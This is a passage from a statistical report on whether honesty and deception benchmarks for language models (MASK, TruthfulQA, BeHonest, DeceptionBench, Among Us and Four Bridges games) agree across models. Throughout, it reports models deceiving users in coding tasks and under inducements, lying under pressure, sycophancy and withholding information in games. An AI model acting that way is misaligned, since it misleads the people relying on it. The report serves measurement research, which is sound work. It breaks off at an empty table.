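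Models from the same developer resemble each other to varying degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, deceived in only 28.0% of those coding tasks. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared the written reasoning of 25 models as they made strategic choices. Anthropic's models clustered tightly, but each OpenAI model was closer to the centre of another developer's cluster than to the centre of OpenAI's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the multiple-choice answers of 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. A shared developer raised this by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8.

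If each developer contributes m models, clustering multiplies the variance of a correlation by roughly

1 + (m − 1) ρ_x ρ_y,

where ρ_x and ρ_y are the shares of the variance on each test that lie between developers. If both shares are 0.6, the factor for the researcher's sample is 1 + 3 × 0.36, or about 2.1. The 24 models then carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the interval around 0.3 widens from between −0.12 and 0.63 to between about −0.33 and 0.75. If models from one developer resemble each other on only one of the tests, the factor stays near 1.

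Very large samples have this problem too. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran safety benchmarks on 192 models, but 36 came from Alibaba, and two entries in the catalogue they used appeared to be the same model under different names.

One remedy is to resample whole families, as Desai and colleagues did. The researcher draws six developers at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the models from each developer drawn, and recalculates the correlation. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the correlations give the interval. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) used this kind of resampling on conversations grouped by pair of models, and got intervals about 1.5 times as wide as ordinary ones. With six developers, only 462 different draws are possible, so the interval would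 be rough. MacKinnon (2026) warns in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that no method for clustered data is reliable in every case.

The researcher could also keep only one model per developer. This removes most of the dependence, but with six models the interval around 0.3 runs from −0.68 to 0.89. An easier check is to leave out each developer in turn. When Contreras did this with 17 developers, no correlation with an absolute value of 0.20 or more changed sign. This shows that no single developer produced the result, but it doesn't narrow the interval.

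Grouping models into families by developer is imperfect, because one company may build on another's model. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees from models' outputs using methods from genetics, which could help when developers do not disclose which model they built on.

### Unreliable scores

Chance error in the scores pulls their correlation towards zero. A model that lies on about 30% of questions in the long run may lie on more or fewer in a sample of 200. The standard error of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. For a test of 50 games, it is 6.5 points.

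Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between models. If the models' true lying rates have a standard deviation of 6.5 points on both tests, the reliability of the question score is 6.5² / (6.5² + 3.2²), or about 0.8. For the game it is 6.5² / (6.5² + 6.5²), or 0.5. The correlation to expect is then

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_x × reliability_y).

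A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.44. Statisticians call this attenuation.

The best remedy is more data. By the Spearman–Brown formula, making a test K times as long raises its reliability from ρ to Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). Two hundred games per model would raise the game's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the expected correlation from 0.44 to 0.56. Sampling several replies to each question would also help, because a score based on one reply per question depends partly on chance. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) drew five replies per scenario from each model and found that many deceptive recommendations became honest on another draw, while honest ones seldom changed.

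Repeating a test on one model isn't enough to establish the test's reliability in this sense. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports test–retest figures for TruthfulQA of 95.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and 91.4% through the chat interface. Even with figures this high, small changes in scores can reorder models that differ by only a point or two. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes the same problem in psychology. A task that produces the same effect in nearly everyone suits an experiment, but it may be useless for ranking people because they differ so little.

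Researchers sometimes reverse the attenuation formula and divide the observed correlation by √(reliability_x × reliability_y). In the example, 0.44 / 0.63 gives 0.7. The interval must be divided by the same number, so with 24 independent models, 0.04 to 0.72 becomes 0.07 to 1.13, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. The correction is much less trustworthy when the reliabilities are poorly estimated. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how hard images are to learn, separately for 100 classes of image. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value for 70 of the classes, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the formula. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the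 formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations.

Correcting for noise can still help show whether noise plausibly explains a weak correlation. In Contreras's comparison of questionnaire scores with people's ratings, the correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71 after correction, so noise could have hidden a strong link, although the uncorrected interval included zero. The correlation for guardedness, whose ratings were the most reliable, only went from −0.14 to −0.18, so unreliable ratings could not explain why the questionnaire scores failed to match them.

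### A narrow range of models

As Campbell and Fiske noted, a narrow sample also lowers the correlation. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which is due to Thorndike:

R = (S/s) r / √(1 + r² (S²/s² − 1)).

Here r and R are the correlations in the narrow sample and the wider group, and s and S are the standard deviations of one score in each. If S is twice s, a correlation of 0.70 in the wider group falls to 0.44 in the narrow sample, even without measurement error. Narrow samples and measurement error often occur together. If the standard deviation of the models' true lying rates were halved, the reliability of the 50-game score would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

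The correction formula assumes that the two scores have a linear relation with even scatter, and that researchers selected the models by one of those scores. Researchers more often select models by capability or release date, which requires a different formula. It is usually better to test older and smaller models too and see whether the correlation rises. The correction is unsuitable for choosing among this year's leading models, because the low correlation within that narrow group is the relevant one.

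### Capability

Adding small and old models brings in large differences in capability, which can create a correlation between two honesty tests. Partial correlation estimates what would remain among equally capable models. With c for a capability score, it is

r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)).

If two honesty scores correlate 0.4 with each other and each correlates 0.5 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.2. With 24 independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.57.

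Capability can also hide a correlation between two honesty tests. TruthfulQA scores tend to rise with knowledge, whereas MASK honesty scores fell with training compute. Suppose one such test correlates 0.5 with capability, the other correlates −0.5, and the two correlate 0.05 with each other. The partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.05 + 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.4, so a study that reported only the raw correlation would miss a moderate relation.

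The researcher needs a good capability score for this. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into the single weighted sum that best separated the models. This sum captured 71% of the variance among chat models. They then correlated it with safety benchmarks. MT-Bench, which people had used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks (0.68).

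Controlling for a poorly measured variable removes only part of its influence. In the first example above, suppose the capability score has a reliability of 0.625. The correlation between true capability and each honesty test is then 0.5 / √0.625, or about 0.63. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.4, so capability explains the whole raw correlation, and the 0.2 that remained after controlling for the capability score was an artefact of measurement error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that such false findings are most frequent in large samples with moderately reliable measures, where the error rate can approach 100%. A composite of 12 benchmarks may measure general knowledge very reliably and still be a poor measure of the skill that matters, such as following the rules of a game.

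A partial correlation that controls for capability can also remove some real differences in honesty. If the developers with the most compute also do the most honesty training, capability and honesty will rise together. Comparing models of similar capability from different developers would help, if there are enough such models.

### Different constructs, formats and skills

If the correlation stays low even with reliable scores, a wide range of models and a control for capability, the tests may define honesty differently. Existing tests differ in how they score a model that doesn't answer, so the researcher can rescore both tests under one rule and see whether the correlation rises.

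A model's honesty may depend on the circumstances, even when the definition and scoring rule stay the same. On Xu and colleagues' long-running tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of cases under neutral instructions and in 99.6% when given an inducement. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 58.3% to 83.3%, so the inducement reversed which model was more honest. Tests with and without inducements might each be reliable and still rank models differently, because honesty under temptation is a different tendency from honesty when there is nothing to gain.

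A difference in format can have a similar effect even when there is no difference in honesty. Li and Ni compared two small models, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the same school science questions. Llama led by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, and Qwen led by 16.6 when it contained two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead and hides the reversal. A researcher can check for this kind of method variance in honesty tests by presenting the same situations in several formats and comparing the rankings, or by extending the study to measure every trait with every method.

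One test may also measure skill at deceiving while the other measures willingness. Shi and colleagues regard it as established that models can deceive strategically, and think the open question is when they will. The *Werewolf* test mixes skill and willingness because it scores a model by how often it fools the other players. The researcher can measure skill separately by ordering every model to deceive and recording how often it succeeds. If the original game score correlates more strongly with this measure than with lying on the questions, the game mostly measures skill. Counting attempts to deceive instead of successes would make the game a better test of honesty.

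### Shared judges and shared training

A strong correlation needs the same scrutiny, because it may come from biases in the LLM judges, even when their labels are consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that repeated their verdicts very consistently (above 0.95) but strongly favoured answers based on their position in the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than the judges were, especially models from the judge's own developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

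Two scores can also share chance errors if they come from the same replies. If a judge and a probe both assess the one reply in which a model happened to lie, both scores drop. Li and Ni therefore calculate correlations between scores from separate runs. For honesty tests, this would mean drawing one set of replies for the judge and another for the probe.

Adding a third measure that uses a different method is another way to check whether two tests correlate only because both measure honesty. If honesty is the only thing linking MASK, a game and a probe, and its correlations with them are a, b and c, all positive, then the correlation is ab between MASK and the game, bc between the game and the probe, and ac between MASK and the probe. Since b² is at most 1, ac must be at least ab × bc. For example, if MASK and the game correlate at 0.6, and the game and the probe at 0.5, then MASK and the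 probe should correlate at 0.30 or more. A correlation of 0.05 would suggest that MASK and the game share something besides honesty, such as a judge. Small samples limit this check as well. Contreras's correlation of 0.18 between questionnaire scores and people's ratings of responsiveness is below the 0.32 that one common factor would require, but with only 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

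Shared training is harder to rule out. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they saw the same benchmark during training or were trained in similar ways. If some developers train on both public honesty benchmarks and others on neither, the two scores will correlate strongly across developers, even if the training only taught models to recognise the tests. Private questions, such as MASK's, partly protect against memorised answers but less so against training on similar questions.

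A researcher can check whether differences between developers explain the correlation by subtracting each developer's average on each test from its models' scores, then correlating the results. If the correlation mostly disappears, it came largely from differences between developers. It could still reflect real honesty, since some developers may have trained their models to be honest in general. Tests written after the models' release, in formats no developer could have trained on, would help distinguish general honesty from preparation for the benchmarks.

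### Correlations, rankings and the top models

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the scores themselves, so one extreme model can dominate it. If 11 models' scores on two tests are unrelated, adding a tiny model that scores five standard deviations below their average on both raises the Pearson correlation from zero to 0.68. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with the model's position in the ranking, rises from zero to only 0.23. But ranks ignore the size of gaps, so a gap of 0.1 points between neighbours counts as much as a gap of 20. A large difference between the two coefficients is a good reason to look at the scatter plot.

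A high value of either coefficient doesn't guarantee that two tests agree about the best models. If they put the top five of 12 models in opposite orders but agree on the other seven, the rank correlation is still 0.86. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes at companies, is an example from outside honesty research. Its ranking of 12 models correlated 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but its second-place model came fifth on the real changes. The models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes were so close that small differences could reorder them. Honesty scores for leading models may be just as close, so the gaps and margins of error at the top matter as well as the overall correlation when choosing among them.

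### Interchangeable scores and a common trait

Two scores are interchangeable if a buyer choosing between models would reach much the same decision with either. For normally distributed scores, the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This share is 86% at a correlation of 0.9, 75% at 0.7 and 60% at 0.3, compared with 50% by chance. The buyer has the same problem whether a low correlation comes from noise, differences in format or tests that measure different constructs. *Understanding the Impact of Convergent Validity on Research Results* (2010) notes that alternative measures of one construct rarely agree perfectly, and argues that even modest departures from perfect agreement affect research results.

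Tests can measure a common trait even if they agree too weakly to substitute for one another. Suppose honesty correlates 0.6 with each of ten tests, which otherwise have nothing in common. Any two of the tests then correlate only 0.36 and rank 62% of pairs of models in the same order. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all ten has a reliability of 0.85, and it correlates 0.92 with honesty. In the same way, a whole exam can measure a student's ability well even though each question measures it poorly. This example assumes that the shared trait is honesty rather than capability, which the correlations among the ten tests can't establish.

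Rejecting interchangeability therefore takes less evidence than rejecting a common trait. If two tests with reliabilities of 0.8 show no correlation across 12 independent models, the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.57, which is far too low for interchangeable scores. Correcting for unreliability raises that limit to 0.72, so the tests could still share a strong common trait. If the correlation were still zero across 80 independent models, the corrected limit would be about 0.27, which would rule out a strong shared trait but not a weak one.

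## Published question-and-answer scores compared across models

Researchers have seldom run several honesty tests on the same models and published every score. More often they have compared scores on one honesty test with accuracy, training compute or general capability. These comparisons are useful but only indirect evidence about whether the tests agree. If one test's scores rise with capability and another's fall, the two will tend to rank models of widely varying capability in opposite orders.

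### MASK, accuracy and training compute

Ren and colleagues ran MASK on 30 models, comparing what each model said under pressure with what it said when asked neutrally. Among 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. If the 27 models were independent, the 95% interval for the honesty correlation would run from −0.80 to −0.28. The real uncertainty is greater because the models come from only five developers, but this sample gives no evidence that models trained with more compute were more honest.

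The correlation between compute and honesty weakened when Ren and colleagues used a stricter score, running each pressure prompt ten times and counting the model as lying if it lied even once. Under this score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%, and that of the small Llama-3.2-1B rose from 13.1% to 35.8%. When larger models were honest, they were honest more consistently. The correlation disappeared once the researchers also excluded examples on which a model had no stable belief.

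How a test scores evasions matters even more. Ren and colleagues list the share of honest answers, the share of lies and the accuracy for each of 32 model versions, so different scoring rules can be compared on the same responses. The correlations in this table were calculated for this report from their figures.

| Honesty score | Rank correlation with accuracy, 32 model versions |
|---|---|
| 1 − P(lie), the official score | −0.55 |
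| Honest answers as a share of all examples | 0.10 |
| Honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies | −0.49 |

More accurate models lied on more examples, yet they also gave honest answers about as often as the others. Both are possible because more accurate models left fewer examples in the remainder, where a model evades the question or has no belief. The remainder was 73% of examples for Llama-3.2-1B and 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last rule in the table ignores the remainder, and the more accurate models still come out less honest under it. Credit for evasion and ignorance is therefore only part of the reason for the negative relation. (The last rule has a weakness of its own: small models probably hold stable beliefs only about the easier propositions, so it compares models on different questions.)

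Evasion affects comparisons between large models too. Llama-3.1-405B lied on 28.0% of examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33.4%, so the Llama model has the better official score. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered honestly more often, on 27.7% of examples compared with 21.6%. About half of the Llama model's examples were neither lies nor honest answers.

### Later MASK results

A later analysis of MASK's public leaderboard, posted on an online forum, found positive correlations instead. Honesty correlated 0.15 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (28 models, 95% interval −0.21 to 0.50), 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles (26 models, 0.23 to 0.70), and 0.47 with LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks (24 models, 0.15 to 0.71). All three correlations rose when the analyst removed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for a model of its capability.

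The gap between −0.60 and 0.52 is too large to be chance. The scoring rule alone can't explain it either, because the leaderboard also uses 1 − P(lie). But the rule's effect depends on which models are in the sample. The original study included models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was accurate on 21% of examples and often had no belief to contradict. People seldom run models that weak on Humanity's Last Exam, so few of the models in the later analysis can have scored much higher through ignorance. Evasion could still have raised the capable models' scores. The leaderboard doesn't give the share of honest answers, so its scores don't show whether the more capable models were more honest or better at avoiding the question.

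Compute is also a different measure from capability. The two ranked the models of 2024 almost identically. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.965 between them for base models, which have had no training as assistants. Since then, developers have made large gains by training models to reason at length before answering, and estimates of pretraining compute mostly don't reflect those gains. A small reasoning model can therefore rank low on compute and high on ARC-AGI-1. Some developers may also have begun to train models to resist the kind of pressure that MASK applies.

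A 2025 risk assessment of leading models suggests that one developer's models can change the correlation between accuracy and honesty. It reports both MASK scores for 18 models, three of them tested with and without extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 86% accurate and 69% honest with extended reasoning, and 80% accurate and 74% honest without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 84% accurate but only 49% honest, while Claude Sonnet 4 was 85% accurate and 94% honest. Across all 21 entries, the rank correlation between accuracy and honesty is 0.20 (again a new calculation). Without the three Claude entries, it is −0.20.

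Neither figure differs reliably from zero. But three entries from one developer determine whether the figure is positive or negative, so MASK scores probably depend more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable the models are. Ren and colleagues, studying the older models, similarly attributed high honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning.

Merging MASK scores from different laboratories into one ranking would be a mistake. Llama-3.3-70B scored 55% in both the original study and the risk assessment, but 46% in *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Qwen2.5-72B scored 51%, 48% and 40% in the same three tests. Llama-3.3-70B stayed ahead in all three, but Llama-3.1-8B's 20-point lead over Llama-3.1-70B in the original study disappeared in the risk assessment. A change of judge may be one cause of such shifts. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), for example,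 replaced MASK's usual judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-5-mini to save money.

### TruthfulQA and general capability

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as progress in safety. A benchmark makes this easy if its scores rise whenever models become more capable. To find such benchmarks, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark's scores and their composite score for capability.

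Scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlated 0.81 with capability across 26 chat models, and 0.83 with training compute. MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge and one of the 12 tests that made up the capability score, correlated 0.83 with that score. TruthfulQA therefore ranked these chat models much as a knowledge exam would.

Early base models became less truthful as they grew larger, but among the 27 base models in this study, TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at 0.70.

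Even among older models, larger ones did not always score lower. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites another early study in which larger models were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Larger models can learn more misconceptions and more corrections, and the prompt affects which they repeat.

How strongly TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability also depends on the format. Ren and colleagues had chat models answer the same questions in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The share of truthful answers had a correlation of only 0.33 with capability. When they combined truthfulness with informativeness, the correlation rose to 0.73. The truth-only score gives full credit for "no comment", so its lower correlation doesn't make it a better measure of honesty.

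TruthfulQA is still useful, because a person who asks about a medical myth needs a true answer, and a more knowledgeable model is more likely to give one. But a higher score on the multiple-choice version is weak evidence that one model is more likely than another to give the answer it believes. The evidence would be stronger if the two models were equally knowledgeable, or if the scores came from one model before and after an honesty intervention that taught it no new facts.

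Sycophancy tests measure how often a model repeats the answer its user seems to prefer. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. On their scale, where higher scores meant less sycophancy, the correlation with capability was −0.67 for chat models and −0.66 for base models. Evaluators have used both TruthfulQA and sycophancy tests as evidence about honesty, but in these samples a more capable model would usually have done better on TruthfulQA and worse on the sycophancy tests.

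Canale found a similar contrast with a different method. He estimated the training effort B needed to bring a model's failures below a fixed level, and fitted it to the number of parameters N:

B = a N^α.

An exponent α of 1 means that the effort needed to correct a fault grows in proportion to model size. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.89 for sycophancy. At those exponents, a 144-fold increase in size from the smallest model to the largest would mean that false answers take slightly less effort to correct and sycophancy takes about 80 times as much. The sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to establish whether the exponent was below 1. These figures measure the effort of correcting a fault rather than how often it occurs, but they are another reason to doubt that truthfulness and sycophancy scores reflect one underlying tendency.

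TruthfulQA and MASK should conflict in the same way, at least among older models. If two tests have correlations a and b with compute in the same set of models, the correlation between the tests must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.83 for TruthfulQA and b = −0.60 for MASK, the correlation between the two tests would have to lie between −0.94 and −0.05. This range is not an estimate of the real correlation, because the two studies used only partly overlapping sets of models. Newer models' MASK scores no longer fall with capability, so the two tests could well agree better for those models, though the agreement might then come from capability.

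Calibration shows that evaluators can sometimes remove the influence of knowledge by changing the score. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, which makes calibration part of honesty on definitions that include self-knowledge. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the model's confidence. It has two components:

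Brier score = E[(p_c − c)²] + E[p_c(1 − p_c)],

where c is the model's confidence and p_c is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model gets nearly everything right. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found that chat models' Brier scores, reversed so that higher was better, correlated 0.96 with accuracy. A score based on the first term alone correlated 0.20. MASK separates honesty from accuracy in a similar spirit, but its credit for missing beliefs lets some of the influence of knowledge back in.

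### Three honesty tests on the same 14 models

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct published evidence. They ran MASK, BeHonest and a test called DeceptionBench on 14 models from 11 developers. Two unrelated tests from 2025 are called DeceptionBench. *DECEPTIONBENCH* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 150 scenarios in five areas of life, such as healthcare and education. The tested model acts either for itself or for a user, sometimes with a reward or threat attached. In the longest version, another model keeps rewriting the prompt until the tested model deceives or a limit is reached.

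Zhang and colleagues cite the other DeceptionBench, by Ji and colleagues, which has 180 items and takes account of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* explains. The scores confirm that this was the test used, because all 14 match whole numbers of items out of 180, to within rounding. For example, 96.67% is 174 items, and 58.89% is 106.

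The three tests agree on two comparisons between groups of models. Larger open models scored higher than those of up to 30 billion parameters, averaging 0.47 on MASK, 0.80 on DeceptionBench and 0.66 on BeHonest, compared with 0.40, 0.67 and 0.56. Among closed models, the "Flash" versions, which developers optimise for speed and cost, scored lower than the others, averaging 0.38, 0.68 and 0.58, compared with 0.57, 0.83 and 0.70. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between efficiency and honesty.

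The groups are very small, though, with four small and five large open models, and two Flash versions and three other closed models. On MASK, much of the large open models' advantage comes from Kimi-K2-Thinking, which scored 64%. Without it, the large models' average falls from 47% to 43%, less than three points above the small models. The large and small models also differ in capability, so the same pattern could arise on all three tests without any shared honesty.

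Individual models' scores give a more mixed result. Zhang and colleagues do not report correlations between the tests, so the correlations below were calculated for this report from their scores. The intervals use Fisher's transformation, which is approximate for rank correlations, and treat the models as independent.

| Pair of tests | Rank correlation, 14 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MASK and BeHonest | 0.43 | −0.13 to 0.78 |
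| MASK and DeceptionBench | 0.36 | −0.21 to 0.75 |
| DeceptionBench and BeHonest | 0.16 | −0.40 to 0.64 |

All three correlations are positive, but none differs reliably from zero. GPT-5.2 came third on every test, but few models were so consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on MASK, GPT-4o came first on BeHonest, and Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for first on DeceptionBench. DeepSeek-R1 came eighth on MASK and tenth on BeHonest. Gemini 3 Flash came last on MASK and BeHonest but fifth on DeceptionBench. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash came second on BeHonest but tenth on MASK and twelfth on DeceptionBench.

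Chance error accounts for some of the disagreement. Eight of the 14 MASK scores lie between 39.3% and 42.7%. With MASK's 1,000 public examples, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of those eight models is largely luck. DeceptionBench has only 180 items, which gives a score of 75% a standard error of about 3.2 points. More questions would probably raise the correlations somewhat. They would not do much for a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was 55 percentage points below its DeceptionBench score on MASK while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only three points below. Gaps of that size must come from what the tests ask or how they score the answers. (Small samples are a common problem here: in *Lies We Can See* (2026), MASK honesty correlated −0.16 with success as an impostor in a game, across only 12 models.)

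The same table allows a rough check of discriminant validity, which here means whether honesty tests correlate more with each other than with a test of something else. Zhang and colleagues also ran WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers, on which lower accuracy counts as safer. BeHonest does badly, with a rank correlation of 0.36 with the WMDP safety score and only 0.16 with DeceptionBench. MASK does better, since its correlation with WMDP is 0.01 and its correlations with BeHonest and DeceptionBench are both higher. These differences are unreliable because the table covers only fourteen models. They are also hard to interpret because Kimi-K2-Thinking's WMDP accuracy is under 7%, far below chance, so refusals or unreadable answers must have contributed.

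Averaging the three honesty tests would help only a little. Their mean correlation is about 0.32, which by the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average a reliability of about 0.58. That is too low for ranking models with similar scores. What the tests have in common might also be capability or the developer's general care in training, rather than honesty.

### Disagreement within BeHonest

Part of the difficulty is that BeHonest is a collection of tests. Chern and colleagues originally reported separate scores for self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency on nine models. When all three are scored so that higher means more honest, the rank correlation between self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness is −0.85, with a 95% interval of −0.97 to −0.43. Mistral-7B, for instance, had the second-best score for self-knowledge and the worst for non-deceptiveness. The rank correlation is 0.60 between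 self-knowledge and consistency, and −0.37 between non-deceptiveness and consistency. These correlations are also new calculations, and three of the nine models are versions of Llama 2.

The non-deceptiveness score seems to have partly measured incompetence, so its correlation of −0.85 with another part of the honesty benchmark is less alarming than it would be if both parts measured honesty well. The score averages four rates: two for sycophancy, one for lying in stories about a burglar, and one for hiding the werewolf role in a game. The game rate ranged from 7% to 98%, while one of the sycophancy rates ranged only from 23% to 40%, so the game affected the ranking far more. Llama-2-13B ranked as the least deceptive model mainly because it tended to give its role away, with phrases such as "as one of werewolves".

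A different objection is that the average treats a lie that protects a burglary victim and a lie that protects the burglar as equally bad, although many people would think better of a model that told only the first kind. In two of the burglar stories, the model can mislead a burglar into stealing something cheap instead of something valuable. In another, it can help the burglar mislead the police. GPT-4o lied to the burglar every time and never lied to the police. Chern and colleagues attribute the lower lying rates of the two smaller Llama 2 models to weak reasoning. Some of these models' "honest" replies announced a plan to mislead the burglar and then failed to carry it out.

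A single BeHonest score, like the one Zhang and colleagues give for each model, therefore depends heavily on how the parts are weighted. If newer models that score higher on self-knowledge still tend to score lower on non-deceptiveness, much of what each part measures will cancel out in the total, and the total can't correlate strongly with MASK, whatever MASK measures. Comparing MASK with the sycophancy scores alone would be more informative, because both concern how readily a model departs from its own answer under social pressure.

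*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) derives two scores from one set of questions, one for deceptive behaviour and one for deceptive intention. In most of the models tested, both scores rose together as the questions became more complex. The exception was o4-mini, whose scores stayed close to zero. However, both scores come from the same answers, and the correlation is across levels of difficulty within each model. Even if a model's two scores were perfectly correlated, it could still rank as honest on one and dishonest on the other compared with other models.

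## Deception games and agent tasks compared with question-and-answer tests

Nearly all the scores compared so far came from question-and-answer tests. In deception games and agent tasks, a model deals with other parties and makes decisions over several turns, and it can mislead people without stating anything false. Agreement between these tests and MASK would therefore be harder to attribute to a shared format.

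Games that assign a deceptive role, such as *Werewolf*, mostly measure skill at deceiving, while games that reward deception without assigning it, such as Four Bridges, come closer to measuring willingness to deceive. In *LieCraft* (2026), a hidden-role game by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, players choose an ethical alignment and then pursue a strategy over a long series of missions, so their choice of side reflects willingness and their later success reflects skill.

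### Skill at playing an impostor

In the party game *Among Us*, a few players are secretly impostors, who try to kill the others (the crewmates) unobserved. Crewmates win by completing their missions or by voting out the impostors after a discussion. *Lies We Can See* describes a 3D version in Minecraft, with two impostors and six crewmates in each match. Each of twelve models played as impostors against every model, including itself. Each model played 96 of the 1,152 matches in each role.

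Across these twelve models, the correlation between MASK honesty and win rate as an impostor is −0.16 (p = 0.61), with a 95% interval from about −0.67 to 0.45. Honest models might therefore be much worse impostors than dishonest ones, or moderately better. The interval is this wide mainly because there are so few models. Noise in the win rates matters less, because each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points and the rates range from 36.5% to 70.8%.

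Even a precisely measured correlation of zero would not be evidence against either test, because the game's rules require an impostor to deceive and every player knows this. A model can play the impostor well and never mislead a user.

Models' win rates as an impostor and as a crewmate correlated at 0.71 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.91). Crewmates have no secret role to hide, so the most likely common factor is general competence at the game, such as keeping track of who was where and arguing well in meetings. Researchers could try to control for this competence using the crewmate win rate, but the result would depend on how that rate correlates with MASK honesty. The partial correlation between MASK honesty and impostor win rate would be −0.23 if MASK honesty and crewmate win rate were uncorrelated, −0.56 if they correlated at 0.3, and 0.08 if they correlated at −0.3.

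Impostors did not win mainly by lying. The researchers catalogued 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, and an LLM judge counted them in matches played by the three best and three worst impostors. The best pretended to carry out missions 12.6 times per match, and the worst 1.9 times. False claims made up a somewhat smaller share of deceptive behaviour among the more successful models (correlation −0.42, from only six models).

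Models also succeeded in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash won 70.8% of its matches as impostor and Kimi-K2.5 won 66.7%, but false claims made up 29% of Gemini's deceptive acts and 43% of Kimi's. A test like MASK, which scores only statements, could give these two models quite different scores even though they deceived the crew about equally well.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had earlier built a text-only version of *Among Us* that ranks models on both deceiving and detecting deception. Physical behaviour, such as pretending to work, plays a smaller part in that version. The two versions might therefore rank impostors differently, which is a separate question from whether either agrees with MASK.

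The software that connects a model to the game can matter as much as the model. When GPT-4.1-mini played both sides, changing how the crewmates stored memories and made plans cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. That drop is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. In another trial, two models playing impostors with only a first-person view killed nobody in ten matches. One of them still won a match, because impostors win by default when time runs out. *Lies We Can See* warns that some of the behaviour it labels deception may just be good play.

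### Willingness to deceive in Four Bridges

In Four Bridges, the informed agent can gain by keeping quiet about the death room. If it says nothing and the four players each take a different room, it and two others score 2 points each, and the fourth loses a point. If it discloses the death room and the four players divide the food rooms by lot, two players score 2 and two score 1. Disclosure therefore lowers the informed agent's average score from 2 to 1.5 and raises the others' average from 1 to 1.5.

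In practice, disclosure seldom had even that drawback. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and this rate varied little with its honesty.

Casey and colleagues tested eight models, each in 49 runs as the informed agent against the same mix of opponents. An agent counted as honest if it named the death room, hinted that the room was risky, or steered others away without giving a reason. It counted as deceptive if it lured a player, withheld the information, made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge ("misled"), or offered to take the death room and then went elsewhere ("bluffed"). The table gives each model's results as percentages of its runs. "Active deception" covers luring, misleading and bluffing.

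| Informed model | All deception | Active deception | Withheld | Mixed | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
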